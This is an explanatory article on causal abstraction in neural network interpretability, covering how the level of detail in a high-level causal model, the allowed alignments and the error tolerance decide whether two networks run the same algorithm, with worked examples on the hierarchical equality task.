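# How the level of detail in a causal model decides whether two neural networks run the same algorithm

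## What is being compared when two networks are said to run the same algorithm?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Each artificial neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum, and the network produces its output after several layers of this arithmetic. Anyone with a copy of the network can look at every one of these numbers, but looking at them explains very little. So researchers look for a description of the procedure short enough to fit into a few lines of pseudocode, then test whether the network actually works that way.

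Causal abstraction gives a mathematical test of whether a short description of a network is correct. It treats the network as a large causal model and the description as a small one, and counts the description as correct if changing an intermediate value in the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding value in the description. Two networks then run the same algorithm if one description is correct for both. Whether they pass this test depends on how detailed the description is, because a coarse description fits nearly every network that solves the task, while a very detailed one fits almost none except the network it came from.

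Researchers need to know whether two networks run the same algorithm before they can apply what they have learned about a small network to a large one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives this as a reason to study the question. Interpreting large models takes a prohibitive amount of computation, so an analysis of an equivalent small model could serve for both.

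### A task, a circuit and an intervention

Much of this literature uses one small example, the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists use the task to test abstract thought because the subject has to compare the results of two comparisons. Humans and chimpanzees pass, but pigeons have not been shown to, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025).

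Let each object be a 0 or a 1, and call the four inputs A1 to A4. The obvious procedure is to check the first pair, check the second pair, and check whether the two results agree. As a circuit, which will go by the name P from here on:

- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

The XNOR logic gate outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second does not, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0.

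P is a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a function for each variable that computes it from others. An intervention replaces one of those functions with a constant. For instance, if we hold B2 at 1, A3 and A4 no longer affect C, and C equals B1. Unlike a table of the sixteen inputs and their answers, P also specifies what would happen if B1 or B2 took a value that the inputs did not produce. A network can get all sixteen answers right and still behave differently from P under such an intervention.

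### The circuit inside a network

A neural network is a causal model too, with neurons for variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard built a tiny one by hand so that P would fit it. It has thirteen variables: four inputs X1 to X4, two hidden layers of four neurons each (H1 to H4 and K1 to K4), and an output Y. Every neuron after the inputs applies ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Written out, the weights amount to this:

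- H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2), H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1), H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4), H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)
- K1 = ReLU(H1 + H2 − H3 − H4), K2 = ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2), K3 = ReLU(H1 + H2), K4 = ReLU(H3 + H4)
- Y = ReLU(K1 + K2 − 0.99·K3 − 0.99·K4)

The sum H1 + H2 is the absolute difference between X1 and X2, so with binary inputs it is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing one. H3 + H4 does the same for the second pair. That leaves four cases, which cover all sixteen inputs:

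| First pair | Second pair | H1 + H2 | H3 + H4 | K1, K2, K3, K4 | Y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network's answer is yes when Y is 0 and no when Y is above 0. (The −0.99 weights look odd, and for bits the network could do without them. They earn their place when objects can be larger numbers: two pairs that differ by 3 and by 2 should still count as alike, and the subtraction pushes Y down to 0 in that case.)

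To claim that P describes this network, one has to give an alignment, which states which parts of the network stand for which variables of P and how the values of those parts translate into values of the variables. Here each Xi stands for the input Ai, H1 and H2 together stand for B1, H3 and H4 together stand for B2, and Y stands for C. B1 is 1 if H1 and H2 are equal and 0 otherwise, and B2 depends on H3 and H4 in the same way. C is 1 if Y is at most 0. The four K neurons don't stand for any variable.

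*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any alignment of this kind combines three operations, and the example needs all three. One removes variables. Here it removes the K neurons, so that Y depends directly on the first hidden layer. Another groups variables, so that H1 and H2 become a single variable whose value is a pair of numbers. With binary inputs, that pair is always (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The third merges values, so that (0, 0) becomes B1 = 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become B1 = 0.

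Merging values is the step that can go wrong. It works here because the layers after the first hidden layer depend on H1 and H2 only through their sum, which is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the next layer gave H1 and H2 very different weights, B1 = 0 could lead to two different outputs depending on which neuron was active, and in that case the alignment would fail.

P is then a constructive abstraction of the network, meaning a smaller model that one gets by grouping variables and merging their values in such a way that interventions still agree. Write L for the low-level model (the network) and H for the high-level one (here P). Let τ be the map from settings of the network to settings of P, and ω the map from interventions on the network to interventions on P. The condition is

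τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)) for every permitted intervention i.

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same thing as translating the intervention and then running P.

The restriction to permitted interventions matters. Suppose an intervention sets H1 and H2 both to 1 while the second pair matches. Equal neurons ought to mean B1 = 1, so P gives C = 1. But in the network H1 + H2 = 2, so Y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the answer is no. This mismatch does not count against P because the definition allows the value maps to be partial. No input makes H1 and H2 both 1, so the map assigns no meaning to that combination.

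### Swapping values between inputs

A simple way to use only values that do occur is to take them from another input. An interchange intervention runs the model on one input, the base, while setting some internal part to the value it takes on a different input, the source. One then makes the corresponding change in the high-level model and compares the results.

In P, the base input (1, 1, 1, 0) gives B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, so C = 0. The source input (0, 1, 0, 0) gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, so C is also 0. Replacing the base's B1 with the source's makes both intermediate variables 0, so they agree and C becomes 1.

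In the network, the first hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 0) for the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) for the source. Copying H1 and H2 from source to base gives (0, 1, 1, 0). The second hidden layer is then (0, 0, 1, 1), the sum going into Y is −1.98, Y is 0, and the answer is yes, as it should be. Both original runs ended in no, so the yes cannot have been copied from the source with the neurons. The network had to combine the source's result for the first pair with the base's result for the second.

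One swap proves little, and the number of possible swaps grows fast. In a larger hand-built network with three shapes in place of bits, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues count 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to pair a base with one source and 531,441 ways to combine it with two, and their code confirms that all of them match. Trained networks rarely match everywhere, so researchers report a proportion, the interchange intervention accuracy or IIA. For a single high-level variable V aligned with a set of neurons Z, over a set of inputs D,

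IIA = (1 / |D|²) · Σ 1[ output of L on b with Z set to Z(s) = output of H on b with V set to V(s) ],

where the sum runs over every base b and source s in D, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not. With k variables swapped at once from k sources, the sum runs over k + 1 inputs and the divisor becomes |D| to the power k + 1. One can also weight some interventions more heavily than others by averaging over a probability distribution. If the base and the source are always the same input, nothing changes hands and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

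IIA is 1 for the alignment above, but it would fall to about 0.69 if B1 were aligned with H1 alone, even though the network's accuracy on the task is still perfect. In the swap just described, H1 is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing and the network still answers no where P gives yes. Across all 256 ordered pairs of base and source, the network's answer matches P's in 176.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares only outputs. A high-level model could contain a variable that never affects the answer, and IIA could still be perfect. Constructive abstraction is stricter because it also requires the intermediate values to agree.

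### When no group of neurons will do

In the hand-built network, separate neurons handle separate pairs, which is unusual in trained networks. We could replace H2 and H3 with two mixtures, U = (H2 + H3)/√2 and V = (H3 − H2)/√2, and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the mixing. All the outputs would stay the same. If we then repeat the swap, U and V are both 0.71 in the base, while in the source U is 0.71 and V is −0.71. Copying U changes nothing. Copying V, alone or with U, turns the underlying H2 and H3 from 0 and 1 into 1 and 0. The first pair then counts as different and the second as the same, so the answer is again no. H1 and H4 are 0 in both runs, so copying them has no effect. The mixing loses no information, but no selection of whole neurons from that layer gives the yes that P requires.

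The remedy is to translate the network into new variables before grouping them. A translation is an invertible map from one set of variables to another, so each setting of the old variables corresponds to exactly one setting of the new ones. In the rebuilt network, rotating U and V by 45 degrees recovers H2 and H3, and the original alignment then works. Geiger, Harding and Icard define a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. One has to specify the class of translations allowed.

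Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of a translation that is much harder to accept. In their circuit, D1 computes XNOR(A1, A2) and feeds into nothing, while D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and C copies it. No variable in this circuit compares A3 and A4 separately. Yet one can define B1 as D1 and B2 as XNOR(D1, D2). This map is invertible, and in the new variables the circuit is exactly P. But setting B1 to 0 now requires holding D1 at 0 and also replacing D2's function with one that depends only on A3 and A4 and gives 1 when they differ. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether anyone would want to call this an implementation of P. If there is no limit on translations, the same concern applies to almost any network and any algorithm.

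Nobody can find the right translation for a trained network by inspecting its weights. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents distributed alignment search, a method that learns the translation. The researcher picks a layer, a high-level model and the number of dimensions each variable may occupy. The method runs the network on the base and source inputs, rotates the layer's values in both runs with the same matrix, copies the chosen dimensions from source to base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. The error is the gap between the network's output and the high-level model's output after the matching swap. Gradient descent (many small adjustments that each lower the error) changes the rotation until the outputs agree as often as possible. The network's weights and the high-level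 model stay fixed throughout.

The rotation made a large difference on networks trained for hierarchical equality. With 16 neurons in the layer and both equality variables included, the learned rotation reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. A brute-force search through groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60, slightly above the 0.50 expected from guessing. These are the best of three runs, scored on the data used to learn the rotation, so 1.00 is a favourable estimate of the method's performance, but the gap between the two scores is too large to attribute to luck.

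### Where the definitions come from

These ideas come from research on causal models in general, not from work on neural networks. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues asked when two causal models with different variables could both be true of one system. They proposed a very general form of the condition above, called exact transformation, which requires some map between settings, some map between interventions, and agreement between the two routes. Beckers and Halpern argued in 2019 that this definition is too permissive. In their version, the map between settings determines the map between interventions, so one can't choose the two independently to force a match. They also introduced the term constructive abstraction for the case where each high-level variable has its own non-overlapping set of low-level variables, an idea already implicit in work by Iwasaki and Simon from 1994.

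*Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a review by John Wentworth, raised an early objection to the non-overlapping sets. One system can have two equivalent descriptions, and a high-level model's variables may correspond to non-overlapping sets of variables in only one of them. Wentworth conceded in discussion that his first example, a fluid as an abstraction of colliding particles, didn't work, but a later one holds up better. In it, a low-level model shuffles its variables by a permutation that is itself a variable, and the high-level model contains them unshuffled. Every unshuffled variable then depends on the same low-level permutation, so the sets overlap, at least under the obvious map. He left open the possibility that another map would work.

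Neural networks made the problem common, because concepts in them tend to spread across neurons that also represent other concepts. Geiger and colleagues brought interchange interventions to language models in 2020 and 2021, introduced interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in 2022, and extended the theory in 2023 with translations, which let a high-level variable correspond to a direction across many neurons in a layer.

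### Three readings of "the same algorithm"

Each of these definitions relates one network to one high-level model. Comparing two networks requires another step, which people take in different ways.

With binary inputs, the answer to the hierarchical equality task is yes exactly when the number of ones among A1 to A4 is even, so it doesn't matter how the inputs are paired. A crossed circuit that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, and then compares the two results, gives the same sixteen answers as P. Exchanging the connections of X2 and X3 in the hand-built network produces a network for this circuit. The original and rewired networks are functionally equivalent, meaning that they have the same output for every input of the task, but that doesn't settle whether they run the same algorithm.

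One way to compare two networks is to fix a high-level model in advance and test whether it fits both. P does not fit both networks, at least when alignments can use only groups of neurons. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) both leave every hidden neuron of the rewired network at 0, but A1 equals A2 only in the first, so no group of hidden neurons can correspond to B1. This test gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on the chosen model, so two researchers who start from different models can reach opposite verdicts about the same pair of networks without either making a mistake.

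One could instead ask whether any high-level model fits both networks, which avoids having to guess the algorithm beforehand. The answer here is now yes, because the trivial model, which has only the four inputs and the output, fits them both, as it does any two networks with the same behaviour. Unless the model must include more detail, a yes shows little more than that the networks behave the same way.

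Sun and Toneva treat two algorithms as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. A version of P whose middle variables record "different" in place of "same" is equivalent to P, since one only has to flip the value maps. The crossed circuit is not, since the original hand-built network implements P but does not implement the crossed circuit, again when only groups of neurons are allowed. This reading is attractive because it ignores differences in notation, and because Sun and Toneva can try to estimate equivalence without writing either algorithm down. The comparison still depends on a chosen level of abstraction, which is why they use the word "interpretation" where others would write "algorithm".

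### What the verdict depends on

The level of detail, or granularity, has two parts. One is the number of intermediate variables. P has two, and dropping B2 leaves a model that checks the first pair and then works out the rest in a single step. The other is the number of values each variable can take. B1 and B2 could each take three values, "same", "first one larger" and "second one larger". The hand-built network also fits this finer model, because its first hidden layer represents the three cases as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A network whose hidden neurons held only the absolute difference within each pair would fit P but not the three-valued model.

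Three other settings can change the verdict even when the high-level model stays the same. One is the alignment class, meaning the kinds of alignment one allows. In the rebuilt network with U and V, the verdict changes from no to yes when one allows rotations of the layer instead of only groups of whole neurons.

How well P fits the hand-built network also depends on the inputs. The fit is perfect on bits, but it can fail on decimals. If B1 and B2 check decimals for equality, P outputs yes for the input (1, 0, 0.001, 0), because both pairs differ. In the network, the two differences are 1 and 0.001, Y is about 0.008, and the output is no. A claim that two networks run the same algorithm is therefore always a claim about some range of inputs, even if the range is unstated.

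The comparison also depends on how much error is tolerated. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues turn the exact condition into a graded one by choosing a measure of how closely two outcomes match, a distribution over interventions and a way of summarising the results. The high-level model counts as an approximate abstraction if the result is above a chosen cutoff. IIA is the special case that scores each output as right or wrong and takes the average. The choice of summary can matter as much as the cutoff. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, in an earlier treatment of approximate abstraction, used the largest discrepancy instead of the average. One failed swap among the 256 lowers a model's average score by 0.004, but it is enough to make the model fail when the worst case is used.

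## Why does a coarse model make many networks equivalent and a detailed one almost none?

The circuit P compares A1 with A2, compares A3 with A4, and then checks whether the two results agree. Other circuits give the same sixteen answers by different routes, for instance these three:

- Q is the crossed circuit: Q1 = XNOR(A1, A3), Q2 = XNOR(A2, A4), C = XNOR(Q1, Q2).
- R takes the inputs one after another: S1 = XNOR(A1, A2), S2 = XNOR(S1, A3), C = XNOR(S2, A4).
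- T counts: N is the number of ones among the four inputs, from 0 to 4, and C is 1 if N is even.

These circuits stand in for networks and are small enough that we can test high-level models against them by hand. We test for constructive abstraction without translation, so an alignment may group variables but not mix them first. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this as perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction, and it is the strictest of the definitions in *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019).

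Each input must also correspond to itself, and so must the output. Without this rule, Q would be P with A2 and A3 renamed. Beckers and Halpern's definition doesn't include the rule, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) also adds a constraint to their definition because its networks and algorithms have the same inputs and outputs.

The trivial model fits all four circuits, because it has nothing between the inputs and the output that could fail to match.

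The single-check model adds one variable, B = XNOR(A1, A2), and computes the answer from B, A3 and A4 in one step. It fits P if B1 stands for B and we drop B2. It also fits R if S1 stands for B and we drop S2. Holding S1 at 0 in R makes the answer yes exactly when A3 and A4 differ, as does holding B at 0 in the single-check model.

The single-check model does not fit Q or T, and one pair of inputs is enough to rule out each. In Q, the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), which also ruled out the rewired network, both give Q1 = Q2 = 1. In T, the inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) both give N = 2. In each pair, A1 equals A2 only for the first input, so any value of B we assign to the shared internal state will be wrong for one of the two inputs.

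R also fails if we use the whole of P as the high-level model. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) both give S1 = 1 and S2 = 0, but A3 equals A4 only in the first. A4 enters R at the last step, so no variable before the output can record whether A3 and A4 match. An alignment that first translates R's variables can reverse this result. Q and T fail for the same reason as before, since B1 is the same check as B.

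| High-level model | P | Q | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial model | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Single check (A1 = A2) | fits | no | fits | no |
| P | fits | no | no | no |

For each variable in a high-level model, a network must meet two conditions. Some group of the network's variables has to carry that variable's information, and overwriting the group has to change the answer in the predicted way. Under the trivial model, the network only has to give correct answers. Each variable we add introduces new conditions and removes none, and because networks can solve the task in many ways, each new condition tends to rule out some of those ways.

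### What carries over from one level to another

If a high-level model fits a network, and a still coarser model fits that high-level model, then the coarser model also fits the network. Beckers and Halpern prove this for a looser relation called uniform transformation, and Sun and Toneva prove it for their alignments. In the hand-built network, for example, the group of H1 and H2 stands for B1, and B1 stands for B in the single-check model, so the group also stands for B.

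Two networks that agree under a fine model therefore agree under every coarsening of it. If P fits two networks, so do the single-check model and the trivial model. Disagreement carries over to every refinement. The single-check model fits P but not Q, so no refinement of it can fit both, because the single-check model would then fit Q too. Once the single-check model has failed, we don't need to test P against Q and T. A negative result is also more informative than a positive one, since P and R agree on the single check but disagree once we add the other check.

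Two alignments can be chained only if the resulting alignment belongs to the allowed class. This always holds for groupings, but a narrower class could exclude the result. Errors can also add up when the fit is only approximate. Sun and Toneva show that if each of two steps changes the output by less than η, the two together change it by less than 2η. An exact coarsening adds no error, but if a model barely passed, an approximate coarsening of it may not.

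The definition of constructive abstraction also limits how detailed a high-level model can be. Since Beckers and Halpern allow no empty or overlapping groups, the model can't have more variables than the network it describes. T has only one intermediate variable, so no model with two can fit it, whatever those two compute.

The number of hidden neurons in the smaller of two networks limits how many intermediate variables they can share. The hand-built network of Geiger and colleagues has eight hidden neurons, so it can share at most eight intermediate variables with any other network, even one with billions of neurons. For networks with thousands of neurons, the limit is far above the one or two intermediate variables of P and the single-check model. It matters more when someone describes a large network component by component and then looks for the same description in a small one.

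A similar limit applies to values, because every high-level value has to correspond to some low-level value. N takes five values, while B1 and B2 together take four, so T cannot be a high-level model of P. Real-valued neurons make this limit irrelevant in most networks, but the limit on variables still applies.

Beckers and Halpern require every high-level state to correspond to some low-level state, because the looser definition allows high-level models with invented detail. To show this, they take an arbitrary causal model and add a switch that influences every other variable and is always on in the runs under consideration. The other variables can behave in any way when the switch is off. Under the looser definition, this enlarged model still counts as a high-level version of the original, even though it is more detailed.

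### Coarsenings that fail

We can make a detailed model coarser by merging values, but some merges are impossible. In T, we can merge the values of N into "even" and "odd". The counts 0, 2 and 4 all lead to yes, and 1 and 3 both lead to no, so the merge loses nothing that matters later. We cannot merge them into "2 or fewer" and "3 or more", because a count of 3 leads to no and a count of 4 leads to yes. Setting the count to "3 or more" would therefore have no single effect.

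*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) puts the underlying point in general terms: one high-level intervention can correspond to several low-level ones, because several low-level states share a high-level state. A merge is sound only if all of those low-level interventions have the same high-level effect. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, call this requirement the abstract invariance condition. Let τ be the map from low-level to high-level values, and let f be the function that computes any one group of variables. Then, with all outside factors held fixed,

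if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ(f(v₁)) = τ(f(v₂)).

Two settings with the same high-level description must produce results with the same high-level description.

In their simplified example, diet affects two kinds of cholesterol, HDL and LDL, each either high (1) or low (0). The probability of heart disease is 0.9 if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 otherwise. Adding the two values gives "total cholesterol", which is 1 both when only LDL is high and when only HDL is high. Forcing the first combination gives a risk of 0.9 and forcing the second gives 0.1, so no high-level model can represent the effect of setting the total to 1.

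Subtracting HDL from LDL works because the difference separates high LDL with low HDL from low LDL with high HDL, and merges only "both low" with "both high", which carry the same risk. The sum and the difference each take three values, so the two models are equally detailed, but only the one that uses the difference is valid.

Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model for a given set of groups and merges exists exactly when the low-level model, or another with all the same causal behaviour, satisfies the condition. To build the high-level model, they take any low-level value that each high-level value covers, run the low-level function on it, and merge the result. The condition guarantees that every choice of low-level value gives the same merged result. So once a researcher has chosen what to group and merge, the network determines the high-level functions.

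Fitting those functions to observations instead can produce a model that badly mispredicts the effect of an intervention. In another of their examples, a drug taken in two doses helps only wealthy patients, who are also likelier to take both doses. Of the patients who take both, 85 percent recover, but if everyone had to take both, only 50 percent would. A high-level model with one variable for treatment and one for recovery can match every observed frequency and still predict that 85 percent would recover if everyone had to take both. The model built from the low-level functions has the same two variables and correctly predicts 50 percent.

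*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) handles a merge that breaks the condition by first reconstructing the low-level inputs that the merge discarded, then building the high-level function. For T, one could reconstruct "3 or more" by drawing at random from the inputs it covers. Four of the sixteen inputs contain three ones and one contains four, so the resulting model would output yes one time in five. This average is usable, but it no longer describes what T does with a particular count.

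When groups overlap, setting one high-level variable can also restrict the values another can take. Beckers and Halpern consider an image of 100 by 100 black or white pixels and a high-level model with two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so if the whole upper half is black, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels. Replacing the two variables with a single count of the black pixels in the two halves together avoids the problem.

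A network therefore has only certain levels of detail available, not a smooth scale of them. The five values of N can be grouped in 52 ways, including the one that merges nothing. Only 10 of these keep even and odd values apart, and the other 42 yield no valid model of T.

### One model is not yet a level

The single-check model fits neither Q nor T, but the two networks work differently, because Q compares pairs and T counts. A single model can only separate the networks it fits from those it doesn't, and the ones it doesn't fit may have nothing in common.

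To compare networks at a level, we need the rival models at that level as well. Take the level to be one intermediate variable with two values. Four bits allow 32,767 different variables of this kind, if we ignore which value we call 1 and leave out constants. Only six of them belong to a model that fits any of the four circuits:

| What the intermediate variable records | P | Q | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
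| Whether A1 = A2 | fits | no | fits | no |
| Whether A3 = A4 | fits | no | no | no |
| Whether A1 = A3 | no | fits | no | no |
| Whether A2 = A4 | no | fits | no | no |
| Whether A1, A2 and A3 contain an odd number of ones | no | no | fits | no |
| Whether all four inputs contain an even number of ones | fits | fits | no | fits |

P and Q pass the last row even though they don't count anything. If we group B1 and B2 and record only whether they agree, we have the evenness of all four inputs, and the output copies it. R fails that row because A4 arrives too late.

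No two circuits have the same column, so all four differ at this level. The single-check model alone would not have distinguished Q from T.

Two circuits can also share a model at a given level without running the same algorithm. P and Q share the evenness model, and P and R share the check on A1 and A2, but Q and R share no model. If sharing one model were enough, P would run the same algorithm as both Q and R, yet Q and R would run different algorithms. Comparing whole columns avoids this contradiction, but nobody can fill in the whole column for a trained network. Researchers therefore have to choose a few rival models, and a match is evidence only relative to those models.

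### If any shared level will do

The trivial model fits any two networks that behave alike, so if any level of detail is allowed, two such networks always share a model. Sun and Toneva state this as a theorem. If two networks count as the same whenever they share a model at some level, then sameness is just functional equivalence. The theorem has three parts, all about two networks with the same outputs on a task.

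The proof starts with the trivial model, in which the alignment matches input with input and output with output and leaves everything else undefined. There are no interventions on intermediate variables to check, so two networks with the same outputs both fit the same trivial model. Conversely, two networks that exactly fit a common model must have the same outputs. Two networks therefore share a model at some level of detail if and only if they behave alike.

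One could instead say that two networks run the same algorithm if both are abstractions of one more detailed network. Sun and Toneva show that any two networks meet this definition too. They build a network that runs both originals side by side on the same input and averages their outputs. Dropping one half leaves the other, so each original is an abstraction of the combined network.

This proof compares each original network's output with the output of its own half of the combined network, not with the average of the two halves. Using the average would fail under the stricter rule applied to P, Q, R and T. On input (0, 0, 0, 0), holding B1 at 0 changes the output of P's half to 0 while Q's half still outputs 1, so the combined network outputs 0.5.

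The conclusion still holds for these circuits because they can be combined another way. The network also computes the answer a third time, directly from the inputs, and outputs 1 if an odd number of the three results are 1. If an intervention disturbs P's half, the other two results still agree and cancel out, so the output equals the result from P's half. The same holds for Q's half. P and Q therefore both fit this network, with the output of each matched to the network's output.

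The last part of the theorem concerns networks with a spare variable, meaning one that never affects the output. If both networks have one, Sun and Toneva claim that an invertible translation turns either network into the other. The argument uses a fact about real numbers: for any n and m, there is a one-to-one correspondence between lists of n real numbers and lists of m real numbers. A single spare variable therefore has room for all the working variables of another network. (Translations this free would also remove the cap on the number of high-level variables, since one neuron could hold any number of them.)

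Showing that this translation respects interventions takes more care than Sun and Toneva suggest when they call it easy to see. If P and Q have a spare variable that is always 0, the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both leave P with B1 = B2 = 1, but they lead to Q1 = Q2 = 1 and Q1 = Q2 = 0 in Q. No function of P's hidden variables alone can recover both states. The translation would also have to read the inputs, or the spare variable would have to contain the missing information. The other two parts of the theorem don't depend on this one, and they are enough for the collapse.

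Sun and Toneva conclude that a comparison has to fix its level of abstraction and restrict its alignments. They argue that any meaningful comparison must therefore accept that one network has several correct interpretations at different levels, and that many networks implement the same interpretation.

### How much a model leaves open

After fixing a level of detail, Sun and Toneva measure how much networks can differ at that level. They hold the architecture constant, which fixes the network's variables, and let the weights vary. The implementation set of a high-level model A contains every setting of the weights that A fits under some allowed alignment. The distance between two implementations depends on how much their internal values differ across the task's inputs.

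They use this distance to define two quantities. Interpretive compression is the diameter of the implementation set:

κ(A) = the largest distance between any two implementations of A.

The gap between two high-level models is the Hausdorff distance between their implementation sets. To compute it, find how far each implementation in one set is from the nearest implementation in the other, do the same in the opposite direction, and take the largest of all these distances. If the two sets are identical, the result is 0. (With infinitely many implementations, "largest" and "nearest" become limits that no particular implementation may reach.)

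Both quantities are easy to calculate in a toy architecture with two hidden bits, each computed from the four inputs, and an output that can depend on both bits and the inputs. The distance between two implementations is the share of hidden values that differ across both bits and all sixteen input combinations. For now, each model has only one allowed alignment, in which the first bit stands for B or B1, the second stands for B2, and 1 always means "same". The last column compares each model with its crossed counterpart, which checks A1 against A3 and, if there is a second check, A2 against A4.

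| High-level model | Ways to fill the hidden bits | Compression κ | Distance to the crossed counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial model | 4,294,967,296 | 1 | 0 |
| Single check | 65,536 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A bit that the model leaves free can be any of 65,536 functions of the four inputs. The trivial model leaves both bits free, so two implementations can differ in every hidden value. The single-check model fixes one bit, so they can differ in at most half of the hidden values, and P fixes both, so they can't differ in any.

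In the last column, the checks "A1 = A2" and "A1 = A3" give different results whenever A2 and A3 differ, which is half the time. In the single-check case, the free bit can match perfectly, so only a quarter of the hidden values differ. With P and Q, each of the two bits differs half the time. Models further down the table allow fewer implementations, and the two ways of pairing the inputs differ in more of their hidden values.

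Sun and Toneva describe the two limits of this pattern. If the high-level model is the network itself and only one alignment is allowed, that network is the only implementation. Compression is then 0, and any equivalent interpretation must be of a network with exactly the same weights. If the high-level model is the trivial one and every alignment is allowed, any network with the right outputs is an implementation, and compression is at its maximum.

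A wider alignment class or a larger tolerance for output errors can also raise compression. With enough tolerance, any network implements any model. A researcher who tests a detailed model but accepts a loose fit may therefore distinguish between networks no better than one who tests a coarse model.

Compression also limits what researchers can learn by comparing the internal values of two networks. Sun and Toneva derive an upper bound on the distance between two interpretations from the similarity of the networks' representations, but the bound also adds the compression of each interpretation. At the trivial level of the toy architecture, the two compression terms alone add up to 2, and no distance can exceed 1, so the bound is useless. For P and Q both terms are 0, so similar representations can make the bound informative.

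This is why they suggest comparing two networks of different sizes inside the circuit with the least compression. That circuit must still leave room for at least one implementation of each interpretation, so the size cap limits how little compression is possible.

### Different weights, same computation

A network can fail to match a very detailed model because of differences that nobody would regard as algorithmic. The hand-built network for P offers several examples.

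If we swap H1 and H2 along with all their connections, the outputs stay the same, but an input with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0 now makes H1 equal to 0 instead of 1. The four neurons in each of the two hidden layers can be ordered in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 versions of the network. For one layer of 1,000 neurons, the number of orders has more than 2,500 digits.

We can also double the weights going into H1 and halve the weights coming out of it. ReLU turns a doubled input into a doubled output, so the next layer receives the same sum as before. Any positive factor works, so there are infinitely many such versions. We can also add a spare neuron whose outgoing weights are all 0. Similarly, Sun and Toneva mention that a circuit's output stays the same if we describe a variable in a different basis and adjust its function to match, or if we add a variable that doesn't contribute to the output.

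If the high-level model is the original network and every neuron and value must match exactly, none of these variants counts as equivalent. Constructive abstraction allows differences in order and scale, because any neuron may stand for any variable and the value map can treat a 2 in the rescaled neuron as a 1 in the original.

When a network gains an idle neuron, the original network is an abstraction of the enlarged one, because the alignment can drop the extra neuron. But the enlarged network can't be an abstraction of the original, because it has fourteen variables and the original has only thirteen. If two networks had to be abstractions of each other to count as running the same algorithm, adding an idle neuron would change the algorithm.

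Grouping neurons also can't undo mixtures such as U and V in the rebuilt network. *Parasite Features* (2026) says that constructive abstraction may be too restrictive for neural networks, partly because it relies on individual neurons.

Allowing such differences changes the measured compression. In the toy architecture, suppose each hidden bit may record either "same" or "different", as long as the output function compensates. P then has four implementations instead of one. Its compression rises from 0 to 1, because one implementation records "same" in both bits and another records "different" in both. The trivial model also has a compression of 1, but it has more than four billion implementations.

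Rescaling a neuron causes a worse problem than relabelling, because the neuron's raw value moves further from the original as the factor grows, and compression grows without limit. Sun and Toneva measure distance only after a function has extracted part of the internal values. A function that ignored scale and labelling would solve both problems, but whoever chooses it also decides which differences between networks count.

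Some networks fail to fit a detailed model under any labelling. Reordering or relabelling S1 and S2 can't make R fit P, for example, because neither variable depends on A4. When a network doesn't fit a neuron-level model, the cause may be a different route to the answer, as in R, or only a different order of neurons, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

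## Does fixing the level of detail fix the verdict?

Fixing the level of detail does not fix the verdict. The circuit R takes the inputs one after another, and the full model P did not fit it because no variable in R records whether A3 and A4 match. But P does fit R if we translate R's variables before grouping them, even though P still has the same two intermediate variables, with the same two values for each.

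### Turning R into P

R computes S1 = XNOR(A1, A2), S2 = XNOR(S1, A3) and C = XNOR(S2, A4). The translation leaves every variable alone except S2, which it replaces with

B2 = S1 XOR S2 XOR A4,

where XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. S2 is 1 when S1 equals A3, so S1 XOR S2 is always the opposite of A3. Combining that with A4 gives 1 exactly when A3 equals A4. The map is invertible, because S1 XOR B2 XOR A4 gives S2 back. S1 is already P's first check, and C now equals XNOR(S1, B2), so in the new variables R is P, gate for gate.

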